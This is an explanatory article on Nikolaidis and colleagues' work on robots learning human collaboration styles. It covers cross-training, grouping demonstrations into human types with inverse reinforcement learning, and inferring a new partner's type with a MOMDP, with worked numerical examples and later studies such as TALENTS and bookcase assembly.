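# Stefanos Nikolaidis's method for learning human collaboration styles from joint-action demonstrations

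## Why a robot needs a model of its partner

An industrial robot can hold a heavy part while a person works on it. The engineers Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah have studied one such task, in which a person refinishes the two side surfaces of a large box held by a robot arm. The robot can move the box sideways or up and down, and can also tilt it. The job is always the same, but some people start with the left side and others with the right, so the robot has to position the box to suit each person.

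*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes a way for a robot to learn people's different collaboration styles from recordings of them at work. The robot then learns a new partner's preferences while the two work together.

People commonly do the same manual job in different ways. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) point out that assembly-line mechanics have fixed tolerances and completion times but decide many of the details themselves. Factory robots, by contrast, repeat one programme exactly. "People aren't robots, they don't do things the same way every single time," Shah told MIT News in 2013.

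A robot with an excellent plan may still be a poor partner for somebody who works differently. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) cite a finding from research on human teams that teams whose members have similar mental models of the task do better than teams whose models are more accurate but less similar. This counts against having the robot copy an expert team and leaving the worker to adapt to it.

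Nikolaidis and Shah began this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Nikolaidis was a graduate student in Shah's Interactive Robotics Group. Shah had joined the faculty in 2011 after some months as a postdoctoral fellow at Boeing, according to MIT AeroAstro. Ramya Ramakrishnan and Keren Gu, who co-wrote the 2015 paper with them, were also at MIT. By the time the paper appeared, Nikolaidis had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he earned his doctorate. In 2018 he founded the ICAROS laboratory at the University of Southern California.

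### Planning and reward

All of this work models the robot's job as a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of situations, called states, a list of actions, and the probability that each state will follow when the robot takes a given action in a given state. For the box, a state is a position and a tilt, and an action is one small shift or turn. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the box got there.

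The description must also include a reward function, a rule that scores the robot's actions in each situation. A designer might give ten points for holding the left side of the box within the worker's reach and take one point off for every movement. The robot tries to get the highest total over the whole job, so it will make a few moves that lose points if they lead to a position that earns more.

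A policy is a rule for choosing the robot's action from what it knows. Once a designer specifies the states, probabilities and scores, standard algorithms can find the policy with the highest expected total score. If the designer then moves the ten points from the left side to the right, the same algorithms will produce a policy that has the robot turn the box the other way. Fitting a robot to a person therefore largely means finding the right scores.

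The robot can measure where the box is, but it can only infer which side the worker would like to do first from clues such as the direction in which the worker walks. This preference is a hidden variable, meaning that it matters to the job but the robot can't observe it directly. The robot keeps a belief about it, which is a probability for each possible preference. A model that contains both visible and hidden variables is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process, or MOMDP. Its policy depends on both the belief and the position of the box, so the best action is sometimes to keep still until the worker has taken another step.

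Ordinary planning derives behaviour from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, such as a dozen recordings in which the box always comes round left side first, and infers a reward function that would explain it. This spares the designer from writing a reward function by hand, which Nikolaidis and colleagues call tedious and time-consuming, and which the designer would have to do again for every preference.

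### Learning one person by swapping jobs

In their 2013 study, Nikolaidis and Shah had the robot learn each partner separately. They borrowed the method, called cross-training, from human teams, whose members often swap jobs for a while to learn what the others need.

In the task, a person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Even in this simple task, people's preferences differed. Some wanted to place all the screws before any drilling began, while others wanted the robot to drill each screw before they placed the next. Training took place in a simulated workshop and alternated between two phases.

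In the forward phase, both partners do their real jobs, with the person placing screws and the robot drilling according to its current policy. The software counts what the person does in each situation and uses these counts to update the probabilities in the robot's Markov decision process. The person's choices are the only source of chance in this model, so the probabilities describe how this particular person works. The designer decides how much weight the robot's starting guesses carry against the new counts.

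In the rotation phase, the person and the robot swap roles. The person drills, and the robot places screws by drawing at random from its estimate of how the person places them. For each drilling action the person chooses, the software adds a fixed bonus to the reward function for that action in that situation. The software then computes a new policy, and the next round begins. The rotation phase produces a joint-action demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of human and robot actions in which the robot acts as the person wants it to.

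Nikolaidis and Shah tested the method on 36 people recruited at MIT. Each participant first described, aloud and in writing, how they liked to do the task. The experimenters then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that description, because otherwise some robots would have matched their partner's preference by luck. They randomly assigned participants to cross-training or to a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the person placed screws in every round and marked each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, everyone did the task with a real industrial robot named Abbie.

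| Measure | Cross-training | Marking each action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the drilling actions people wanted that matched the robot's policy | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Agreement that the robot followed their preference in the real task (1 to 5) | 4.74 | 3.12 |
| Agreement that they trusted the robot to act rightly and on time (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 |
| Time with person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
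| Time the person stood idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot stood idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Among the 28 people who kept to one preference throughout, the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action also fell further with cross-training. The three timings come only from the 20 participants who said they liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled the previous one, because timings depend heavily on which strategy a person prefers.

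Cross-training cut human idle time by 29%, according to the averages in Nikolaidis and Shah's table. They report a cut of 41%, which MIT News repeated, but 41% is how much longer the comparison group idled. Their figure for simultaneous movement, a rise of 71%, is correct.

The reason cross-training did better is less clear. A demonstration shows the robot the wanted action, whereas a "bad" only rules out the action it has just tried, so the cross-trained robot had better information to learn from. But the people had also learned something. Shah told MIT News that swapping roles lets the person find out what the robot is likely to do, and that this human adaptation improves the teamwork. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, so I would not read it as a clean measurement of how much a better model of the partner helps.

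### Why one model per person does not scale

Cross-training builds a new model for every worker, and larger tasks require more training. The robot learns a person's habits by counting, so it learns about a situation only when it comes up in training. Three screw positions, each empty, filled or drilled, make 27 possible arrangements of the workbench, and one run through the job passes through at most seven. A few rounds are enough here for a person with steady habits. But Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) needed 2,000 states to model the box task in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, and after the same few rounds the model would still rely on the designer's starting guesses for most of them.

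Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that individual models need many training rounds in more complex tasks, which can be tedious for the person. Other systems that learn each user from scratch have the same problem. One example, from the 2014 paper, is a robot wheelchair whose user speaks commands and then scores each thing the chair does.

A second weakness was that policies from cross-training were not robust when people changed their behaviour after training ended, as Nikolaidis reported in his 2014 master's thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques*. A robot that has seen only a few runs by one person has little basis for responding when that person does something new.

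### Planners with ready-made models of people

Other researchers had avoided the training by giving the robot its models of people in advance. Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, did this for a self-driving golf cart that meets pedestrians. Each pedestrian is heading for one of several places, some of them across the road, and this destination is the hidden variable in a MOMDP. To predict how a pedestrian walks to a given destination, the designers used a simplified version of a published model, in which the goal attracts the pedestrian and the vehicle repels them. The cart therefore only had to infer the destination. It did better on safety and efficiency than common alternatives, including a simple rule of stopping whenever a pedestrian came close.

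Game designers used the same idea for computer-controlled helpers. In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) built a dog that helps a human player corner ghosts in a maze. The dog has to infer which ghost the player is after, using a model of the player that is fixed beforehand. In this model, the player is mostly rational, tends to choose moves that bring the current ghost closer to capture, and occasionally switches to another ghost. Twenty graduate students played five levels with the dog, and on the first three it performed about as well as a human expert in the same role. On the fourth, one route could have led to any of three ghosts, and the dog took several turns to identify the right one. Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez extended the idea in *POMCoP* with a game sidekick that plans some of its actions to reveal what its human ally intends.

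Ready-made models work when a designer can say beforehand how a person with a given goal will behave. For example, people walking to a destination mostly take a short path and avoid being run over. There is no comparable formula for how a mechanic likes to have a box held. According to the 2014 paper, the hidden variable in earlier planners also represented what people intended to do themselves, while a robot assistant needs to represent what its partner wants it to do.

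Pilot studies suggested a compromise between the two approaches. Nikolaidis and colleagues found that people kept to a few "dominant" strategies even when a task allowed a very large number of action sequences. If that holds, the robot can learn those strategies from earlier workers, and a newcomer does not have to train it from scratch. The drawback is that the robot has a fixed set of models, so someone who fits none of them is worse off than under cross-training.

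The 2015 method first sorts recorded demonstrations into groups, or human types, whose members share a preference about what the robot should do. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each type. When the robot works with a new person, it treats their type as the hidden variable in a MOMDP and infers it from their actions as they work together.

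## Human types: grouping demonstrations and learning what each group wants

In 2014, Nikolaidis and colleagues defined a human type as a preference about some of the robot's actions in one collaborative task, so people who share the preference belong to the same type. In the place-and-drill task, for example, people who wanted all the screws placed first belong to a different type from those who alternated.

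A type describes the order in which a person prefers to do the actions, rather than a goal or a level of skill. Everyone in this task has the same goal of three drilled screws, whereas the pedestrians around the golf cart were heading for different places. The recordings give only the order of the actions, so a slow beginner and a fast expert who prefer the same order look identical in the data.

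An expert who reviewed the place-and-drill recordings called the two types "safe" and "efficient". These names can sound like personality traits, but the data contain no evidence that "safe" people are cautious in other tasks. Preferences can even change with where a person stands. In the 2015 box experiment, Nikolaidis and colleagues had each participant work from four positions, and how people wanted the robot to hold the box depended on the position.

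### Sorting the recordings

The method starts from joint-action demonstrations that are not labeled by human type, and the number of types is not given in advance. In each demonstration, the human and the robot take turns, and the robot may use its turn to wait.

The software describes each group with a table of probabilities. Each entry is the chance that one action follows another, such as the person placing a second screw right after the first. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out the robot's waiting to keep the sums short. P stands for placing a screw and D for drilling one.

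| Group | P then P | P then D | D then D | D then P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "Efficient" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

To find how well a recording fits a group, the software multiplies the probabilities of all its steps. P P P D D D scores 0.094 with the "safe" table and only 0.0003 with the "efficient" one, so it clearly belongs in the "safe" group. P P D P D D is much harder to place:

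- "Safe": 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.01008
- "Efficient": 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.01152

The software classifies this recording as "efficient" because that type has the higher score. But if the two types are equally common, the probability that this label is correct is only 0.01152 / (0.01008 + 0.01152), or about 53%.

The software first fills the tables with random numbers, because there are no groups yet to calculate them from. It assigns every recording to the table that gives it the highest score, then recalculates each table by counting the steps in the recordings assigned to it. If people in a group placed a screw 40 times and drilled next 32 of those times, the new entry for "P then D" is 0.8. Some recordings may now fit a different table better, so the software repeats the assignment and recalculation until no recording changes group.

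This is a "hard" version of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for finding hidden groups, because each recording counts in full towards a single group. P P D P D D therefore adds all five of its steps to the "efficient" table, and the 47% chance that it was "safe" is then ignored. A soft version would divide the counts between the two tables. The difference is unimportant when the types are far apart, but if many recordings fall in between, they are assigned to groups on the basis of tiny differences in score. An unlucky random start can also produce a poor grouping, so in 2014 Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the procedure 20 times for each possible number of groups and kept the best result.

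The tables account for only the previous action. They can represent "after placing a screw, usually place another" but not "start drilling once three screws are in". Preferences that differ only in such longer patterns could end up in the same group.

Adding groups nearly always improves the fit, so something has to limit their number. The 2014 version used the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from the fit:

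$$\text{BIC} = \ell - \frac{K}{2}\log n$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability of all the recordings, given the tables and the grouping, and $n$ is the number of recordings. $K$ is the total number of free entries in the tables. With $k$ groups and $|A|$ possible actions, $K = k|A|(|A|-1)$, because the probabilities of the next action after any given action must add up to one. The software chooses the number of groups with the highest BIC.

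In the invented example, each table has two free entries. With 54 recordings, a third group would be worth adding only if it made the recordings more than 54 times as probable. If the software distinguished seven actions (placing at each of three positions, drilling at each of them, and waiting), each table would have 42 free entries and the penalty for an extra group would be 21 times as large. A long list of actions and a small set of recordings therefore favour few groups, even if people vary widely.

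The 2014 search also covered only two to ten groups, on the grounds that people tend to have just a few high-level preferences for a task. This ruled out finding that everyone was of one type. In 2015 Nikolaidis and colleagues dropped the criterion and instead added groups until another would no longer significantly reduce the spread within groups.

### Learning a reward function for each group

The recordings in a group show what people want the robot to do in the situations that came up. The method learns a reward function from these recordings so that the robot can handle other situations too. It uses an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004.

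The algorithm works with features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as the number of screws that are in place but not yet drilled. For any policy $\pi$, it calculates how much of each feature the robot would accumulate over the whole job, on average. These totals are the policy's feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \varphi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

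$\varphi(s_t)$ is the list of feature values in the situation at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. For a group $z$ with $n_z$ recordings, the software works out the same totals for each recording. If $f_i$ stands for the totals from recording $i$, the group's average is

$$\hat{\mu}_z = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{n_z}}{n_z}$$

The reward for a situation is a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot \varphi(s)$, so learning the reward function means finding the weights $w$. The software begins with a random policy and compares its totals with the group's. If the group's recordings contain more of a feature, that feature gets a positive weight, and if they contain less, it gets a negative one. Ordinary planning then finds the best policy for these weights. The software looks for the blend of all the policies so far that comes closest to the group's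 totals $\hat{\mu}_z$. If this blend has totals $\mu$, the next weights are

$$w = \frac{\hat{\mu}_z - \mu}{\lVert\hat{\mu}_z - \mu\rVert}$$

and the process repeats until the gap is small enough.

Suppose the only feature is the number of undrilled screws on the bench, counted after each action and summed without a discount. Placing three screws and then drilling them (P P P D D D) gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, while drilling each screw right after placing it (P D P D P D) gives 3. If a random policy averages 5, the feature gets a positive weight for the "safe" type and a negative weight for the "efficient" type. These weights distinguish the types, but a robot rewarded only for undrilled screws would never pick up the drill, so the reward also needs a feature for finished work.

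The designer has to supply these features. The algorithm only finds their weights, so it can't learn a preference that depends on a feature the designer left out.

This problem may have affected a later test of a similar method. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, grouped recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game and learned a reward function for each group. The reward functions used six features, such as putting an onion in an empty pot or serving a soup. In an online study, 125 people played in five kitchens with the resulting computer partner and with one trained on a single average model of human players.

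The strategy-based partner helped people serve significantly more orders in two kitchens. It made no significant difference in the other three, and in one of these people preferred the standard partner. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the preset features produced nearly the same reward function for every strategy. If so, sorting the players would have changed little about how their partner behaved.

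### The place-and-drill test

Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried the method on 54 recordings from 18 people, three from each. The recordings came from the rotation phase of cross-training, when the human and robot swap roles. The human half of each recording was therefore the robot's imitation of that person, and its order of actions matched the person's 88% of the time.

Nikolaidis and his colleagues left out one person at a time, grouped the recordings of the other 17, and then assigned the missing person to a group. The algorithm found two types every time. An expert who didn't know how the algorithm worked also sorted the participants into two types, and the algorithm's labels matched the expert's 96.5% of the time. The order in which people filled the three positions did not affect the groups.

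The software could not return fewer than two types, so the expert's independent labels are better evidence for two types than the software's count. The case was also easy, and Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the clear difference between the two types. In a smaller trial with the box, recordings from six people also fell into two groups, those who started on the left side and those who started on the right.

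They then compared the robot's policy with one from cross-training, using the same three recordings from each person. Most participants had placed the screws in the same order in the real task as in training, so the robot had little to adapt to. The researchers therefore simulated people who, at each step, either repeated the real person's action or, with a set probability, placed a screw at random. They ran 100 simulations for each person and gradually raised the probability of a random placement.

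When the simulated people stuck to their recorded actions, both policies earned similar rewards. As the people deviated more, the cross-training policy did worse, while the type-based policy was unaffected. The type-based policy also did about as well as a policy built on types and rewards that an expert had written by hand. Cross-training learned from only three runs by one person, whereas the type's reward function drew on everybody in the group.

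This result supports the main practical argument for types, that a robot can use what it learned from similar people. But the simulated people deviated at random, which real people do not do. They also changed only the order of their own placing actions and kept the same preference about drilling, so the test provides little evidence about somebody who changes their mind.

### How few types are there?

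Screwing and drilling in three positions allows little variety. Nikolaidis's laboratory later tested the idea on an IKEA bookcase, which has 17 parts and 32 connections. People can make the connections in more than 10²³ orders.

Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) recruited 20 people for *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, and 18 of them finished the bookcase. The researchers showed participants how the connections worked but did not tell them what order to follow. They asked everyone to plan a sequence beforehand and then work as fast as possible. No robot took part at this stage. The researchers wanted to find out whether software could predict which part, if any, a robot should bring next.

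Most people did similar connections in a row, and 14 of them joined all the long and short boards without a break. The researchers therefore divided each assembly into "events", or runs of connections that need the same parts. When they grouped people by the order of their events, they found three main groups. Within these groups, some people attached every shelf on one side before starting on the other, while others attached both sides of each shelf at once.

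At least three of the 18 people belonged to no group. Nemlekar and colleagues name four, but they also list one of those four among people who share an event order.

They then predicted each person's needs from the other 17 people's recordings, using three ways of grouping them:

| Grouping | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| By the order of individual connections | 0.693 |
| By the order of events | 0.796 |
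| By the order of events, then by the order of fetching parts within each event | 0.820 |

Both improvements were statistically significant, though the second is small. All three methods compared whole sequences by how many changes would turn one into another, so the first row does not test the 2015 algorithm. It does show that having few groups does not guarantee good predictions, since grouping by individual connections produced only two groups, each so mixed that it predicted poorly. The event-based predictions were wrong mainly for people outside the groups and at points where people who had worked identically began to differ.

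People fall into a few types when their work is described coarsely, and these types divide further as the description becomes more detailed. The right level of detail depends on the robot's task. A robot that fetches parts can ignore which shelf a person attaches first, since it brings a shelf in either case.

The same researchers built a simple online assembly game to test whether such predictions help. They learned the preferences from 20 players and then recruited 80 others, 52 of whom completed everything. These players took 56 seconds on average when the software supplied the predicted parts and 67 seconds without help. But the game had only one main order of events, so it was a much easier test than the bookcase.

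Ten or more types may sometimes work better than two or three. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which Nikolaidis co-wrote, describes a computer partner for a cooking game that learns from groups of recorded players. In one kitchen, the recordings separated best into 11 groups. A partner trained with 11 groups scored 866 points, compared with 702 for two groups and 649 for 16, which shows that using too few or too many groups can lower the score. These players were simulated agents that the researchers had trained to be varied, so the result doesn't show how many types of human cook there are.

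### Going back to individuals

Learning types requires recordings of earlier workers doing the same job, which may not exist for a one-off product such as a satellite. *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan, Luo and colleagues including Nikolaidis, 2021) proposes learning one person's preferences in a short practice task and applying them to the real one. Someone who leaves the tiring steps until last in one assembly may well do so in another.

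Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, tested this with a robot that fetched parts for a model aeroplane. Eighteen graduate students each did a six-action practice task once. From this single demonstration, the software learned how much weight each student gave to features such as physical and mental effort and keeping hold of the same tool or part. The students had rated the effort of each step themselves. They then built the aeroplane in eight actions while the robot predicted each next action. Whenever a prediction was wrong, the software adjusted the weights.

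The full system predicted 81.8% of actions correctly. Its accuracy would have been 79.2% if it had started from random weights instead of learning from the practice task, and 76.9% without the adjustments. Both differences were significant, but the practice task added only 2.6 percentage points.

People spent 174 seconds waiting when they worked with the predicting robot, compared with 184 seconds with a robot that waited for instructions. The predicting robot didn't significantly shorten the job, which took nearly ten minutes with either robot, but 14 of the 18 students preferred it.

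A follow-up with ten new students found a much larger effect from adding a missing feature. The researchers removed "keeping the same part" from the model and changed the rules so that more people would care about it. A version of the system that could only adjust its existing weights was 71% accurate. Another version, which asked the person to pick a missing feature from a list when its predictions were far off, reached 84%. The experiment was designed to make the missing feature important, but it suggests that having the right features can matter more than having good starting weights, which would apply to type-based rewards too.

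The study didn't include a type-based robot, so it doesn't show that individual models work better than types. The similar accuracies for the aeroplane and the bookcase aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the predictions were different. A designer can also combine the approaches. In 2015 Nikolaidis and colleagues had already suggested starting with the policy for a person's type and refining it as the person and the robot work together.

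More recently, in *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that turn camera images directly into robot movements, without types or reward functions. For each task, they used 100 demonstrations in which one person worked at the table and another steered the robot. In a study, the robot helped all 16 participants assemble a radio.

These robots sometimes helped too soon. The models plan a short stretch of movement at a time, and a stretch in the demonstrations that begins while the robot is waiting may already include the start of a handover. A robot trained on such stretches may hold out a screwdriver before the person is ready. The researchers reduced the problem by steering the robot back towards the positions where it had waited in the demonstrations.

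A model could also fail to learn differences in working order. In a second task, people could attach either the seat or the back of a small chair first, and the demonstrations were balanced between the two orders. A model previously trained on other robot tasks handled both orders, but one trained only on the chair demonstrations succeeded with only one.

This kind of variety also caused trouble in the making of *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of people and robots sharing a workspace. Partners asked to dust a shelf "together" divided and ordered the work in very different ways. *HABIT* solved this by adding a "task workflow" to the instructions, which tells the person and the robot's operator how to interact at each stage.

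## Inferring a new partner's type while working

A new partner could belong to any of the types the robot has learned, and the robot has to work out which one during the task.

### The model and the belief

In 2014, Nikolaidis and colleagues set this up as a MOMDP, and they kept the same form in 2015. For the box task, it has these parts:

- The visible state $x$ is the position and tilt of the box. The 2015 version has 726 combinations.
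- The hidden variable $y$ is the human type. The 2015 version has four.
- The robot's actions $a_r$ are small shifts and turns of the box.
- An observation $o$ is something the sensors pick up about the person, such as a hand movement to the left.
- The reward depends on $x$, $y$ and $a_r$ together, so the same move can gain points with one type of person and lose points with another.

The model also needs three sets of probabilities. $T_x$ gives the chance of each next visible state, and $T_y$ gives the chance of each next type. The observation function $O$ gives the chance of each observation, given the visible state, the type and the robot's action.

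After every step, the robot updates $b(y)$, its belief in each type. Write $s$ for the visible state and type together, and mark the values after the step with a dash:

$$b'(y') = \eta\, O(s', a_r, o) \sum_{y} T_x(s, a_r, x')\, T_y(s, a_r, s')\, b(y)$$

The factor $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The sum covers every type the person might have been a moment ago. If types never change, $T_y$ is one when the old and new types are the same and zero otherwise, so only one term of the sum survives. The movement of the box depends on what the robot does and not on who is watching, so $T_x$ is the same for every type and disappears in the rescaling. What remains is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, prior times likelihood:

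$$b'(y) = \eta\, O(s', a_r, o)\, b(y)$$

The robot can form its starting belief from a few demonstrations by the new partner, based on how probable they are under each group's table. Nikolaidis and colleagues did this for the place-and-drill task, where everyone begins by placing a screw, so the first action reveals nothing about their type. With the invented tables from the previous section and two equally common types, one run of P P P D D D would give "safe" a probability of more than 99%, but the ambiguous P P D P D D would leave the robot unsure. In the box task, a person's movements reveal their preference early enough that the robot can start without demonstrations.

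### How long to wait

Suppose there are two types, "left first" and "right first", and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 0.5. A hand movement matches the person's preferred side with probability 0.7. Moving the box to the correct side earns 10 points, moving it to the wrong side loses 30, and waiting one step loses 1. These numbers are invented. The person's hand goes right once and then left three times.

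| Movement seen | Belief in "left" | Expected points for moving to the likelier side | Choice when looking one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | −10 | Wait |
| Right | 0.30 | −2 | Wait |
| Left | 0.50 | −10 | Wait |
| Left | 0.70 | −2 | Wait |
| Left | 0.845 | +3.8 | Move left |

A robot that looks only one step ahead compares the third column with the one point it loses by waiting. It moves as soon as its belief in either side passes 0.725, which happens after the fourth movement.

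This robot waits only because moving looks worse. A full planner also considers what the robot may learn by waiting. If the robot can wait as long as it likes, losing one point per step, the best plan in this example is to keep watching even when its belief is 0.845. There is a 64% chance that the partner will move left again, which would raise the belief to 0.927, where moving is worth 7.1 points. If the partner moves right, the belief would return to 0.70, and the robot would be better off not having moved. Waiting is worth 4.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 for moving immediately.

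An exact plan has to cover every belief the robot might hold, and there are infinitely many, so finding one takes a great deal of computation. Nikolaidis and colleagues used a solver called SARSOP, which plans for a representative sample of the beliefs the robot could reach from its starting belief. The resulting plan is approximately optimal. Separating the visible variables from the hidden ones also helps, because the robot then needs a belief over only four types instead of all 2,904 combinations of type and box position. Together, the two techniques can handle hundreds of thousands of states.

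The 2014 demonstration with a real robot went much like the example. A worker first walked towards the right side of the box, and the robot's belief in "right first" rose, but the robot stayed still. The worker then came closer and moved slightly to the left. Once the robot was certain enough, it moved the box to the left and rotated it so that the worker could reach the left surface. A robot that acted on its best guess at each moment would have gone the wrong way first. This was a single run by one person, so it doesn't show how often the robot guesses correctly.

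### Who sets the observation function?

The 0.7 in the example stands for the observation function, and Nikolaidis and colleagues set theirs by hand. In 2014 they chose the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution over the floor plan, which gave the probability of each hand position for a person who wanted the left or the right side first.

In 2015, the observations were hand movements. Eight cameras tracked a glove worn by the participant, and the software averaged the hand's position over fixed intervals. It registered a movement when two consecutive averages differed by more than a threshold. Nikolaidis and colleagues again specified the observation function manually and left learning it from demonstrations to future work.

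The abstract of the 2014 paper says the learning takes place "completely automatically, without any human intervention". That is fair for the grouping and the reward weights, once a designer has supplied the features, but not for the part of the model that determines how quickly the robot infers a new partner's type.

An error here can make the robot lose points. Suppose a designer believes that a hand movement matches the preferred side 90% of the time, when it actually does so 70% of the time. After a single hand movement, the robot assigns a 90% probability to that side and calculates an expected gain of 6 points from moving, so the one-step robot moves immediately. It is wrong 30% of the time and loses 2 points on average.

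The model also treats every reading as independent evidence. A person who stands on the left for ten readings may have decided only once to go there, but the robot counts that decision ten times. I suspect this is the more common way for such a robot to become overconfident, since people's movements from one moment to the next are closely related.

### When the partner changes

Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that a person's type stays constant within each demonstration, and they describe no way for it to change during the job. The longer a robot with a fixed-type model watches someone, the more contrary evidence it needs to change its estimate. If its belief in "left" has reached 0.9999, then with the example's probability of 0.7, it must see eleven movements to the right in a row before "right" becomes the more likely type. A worker who changes sides halfway through a shift would get the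 wrong help until then.

TALENTS, the cooking-game partner from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, is built for partners who change. A neural network compresses 50 steps of a simulated player's game into eight numbers and tries to predict the player's next 50 actions from them. The software then sorts players with similar numbers into strategy groups. The same network can generate new players from each group, and TALENTS trains with them until it has learned a way of playing with every group.

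During a real game, TALENTS uses each group to predict what the partner will do next. When the partner acts, groups that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it. This step resembles the belief update in the MOMDP. TALENTS then applies a "fixed-share" rule, which takes the same fraction of every group's weight and divides the total equally among all the groups.

With two types and a share of 0.1, the new weight is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.05, so the belief in "left" never rises above 0.95, however long the person keeps to the left. From there, three movements to the right lower it to 0.85, 0.69 and 0.49. "Left" therefore stops being the more likely type after three observations, whereas the plain update needed eleven.

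The rule has the same effect as a MOMDP in which the person has a 10% chance at each step of switching to a random type, possibly their current one. The 2015 model could therefore have handled partners who change type, given different values for $T_y$.

Letting the robot revise its belief quickly also limits how confident it can become. TALENTS used a share of 0.4, which in the two-type example would hold the belief at about 0.71 even if the person moved left every time. The one-step robot needs 0.725 before it acts, so it would wait forever. TALENTS avoids this problem because it doesn't consider waiting. It plays the strategy that suits the group with the most weight, even if another group is close behind. This is reasonable in a fast game where a mistake wastes a few seconds, but less so for a robot arm about to swing a heavy box.

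To test the rule, the researchers replaced TALENTS's simulated partner halfway through a game with one that had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with a version that lacked only the sharing step. That version failed to adjust to the new partner and scored lower in the second half, which is good evidence that sharing helps when a partner changes abruptly. The test did not cover gradual changes in strategy, which real people may make.

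The researchers also recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, with a different computer partner each time. One partner was TALENTS. Another, GAMMA, had also practised with generated players but did not sort them into groups. The third had trained directly with the original simulated players. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other partners. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from updating the belief during the game.

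TALENTS did badly in a kitchen called Forced Coordination, where the two players have clearly separate duties. These are the scores with simulated partners, for systems trained on the same kind of players that the researchers used in the human study:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
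| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

The researchers suspect that some of the generated players were too incompetent to learn from. In a kitchen where neither player can finish an order alone, TALENTS scores almost no points with a bad partner, so it gets little feedback about which of its actions were useful. The training procedure made this worse by choosing the weakest partners more often. A wide range of types therefore doesn't always help if some of them play this badly.

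### Tiredness and trust

A person's behaviour may also change with their condition. Sengadu Suresh (2024), in *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, counts Nikolaidis's 2014 work among methods that often assume fixed human behaviour, and gives the example of a person and a robot sorting produce on either side of a conveyor belt. When rested, the person throws out anything visibly damaged and inspects the rest closely, but when tired they sort less well and may stop for a while. The robot should then speed up, but only until the person recovers, because working fast uses more energy and is riskier for a person who is active nearby.

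*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaboration using Type-Based IRL* (Sengadu Suresh, Doshi and Banerjee, 2025) turned this into a method that learns from demonstrations by teams. Each partner's type can change during the task, and each keeps a belief about the other's current type, based on the other's actions. The reward function depends on the type, as in the 2015 method. In a produce-sorting task, a robot that modelled human types got more produce sorted than one that ignored them.

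A "type" here is a passing state such as fatigue. Two people with the same preferences can be in different states, so a robot might need to track both preferences and state. In the 2024 version of the model, types change for reasons unrelated to what the partners do. That may be acceptable for fatigue, although a robot that sets a very fast pace would surely tire its partner sooner. It is harder to accept for trust, which depends a good deal on how the robot behaves. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats trust as a hidden variable that the robot's actions can both reveal and change, so its planner can account for how each action affects the person's trust.

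### Partners who fit no type

The robot's belief always adds up to one across the listed types, so it assigns a partner to those types even if the partner fits none of them. If "left" people make a certain movement 2% of the time and "right" people make it 1% of the time, a robot that starts with an even belief will be 67% sure of "left" after seeing the movement. It would be just as sure if the figures were 60% and 30%. The rescaling removes the information that neither type explains the movement well.

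In the box example, the one-step robot moves the box once it has seen two more movements to one side than to the other, which makes it 84.5% confident that the person prefers that side. This takes about three and a half observations on average with a person who does prefer one side, and four with a person who has no preference and moves their hand left or right at random. The robot's belief is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two people. A designer could have the robot track how improbable the person's actions are under every type and call for help when every type fits poorly, but the 2014 and 2015 papers include no such check.

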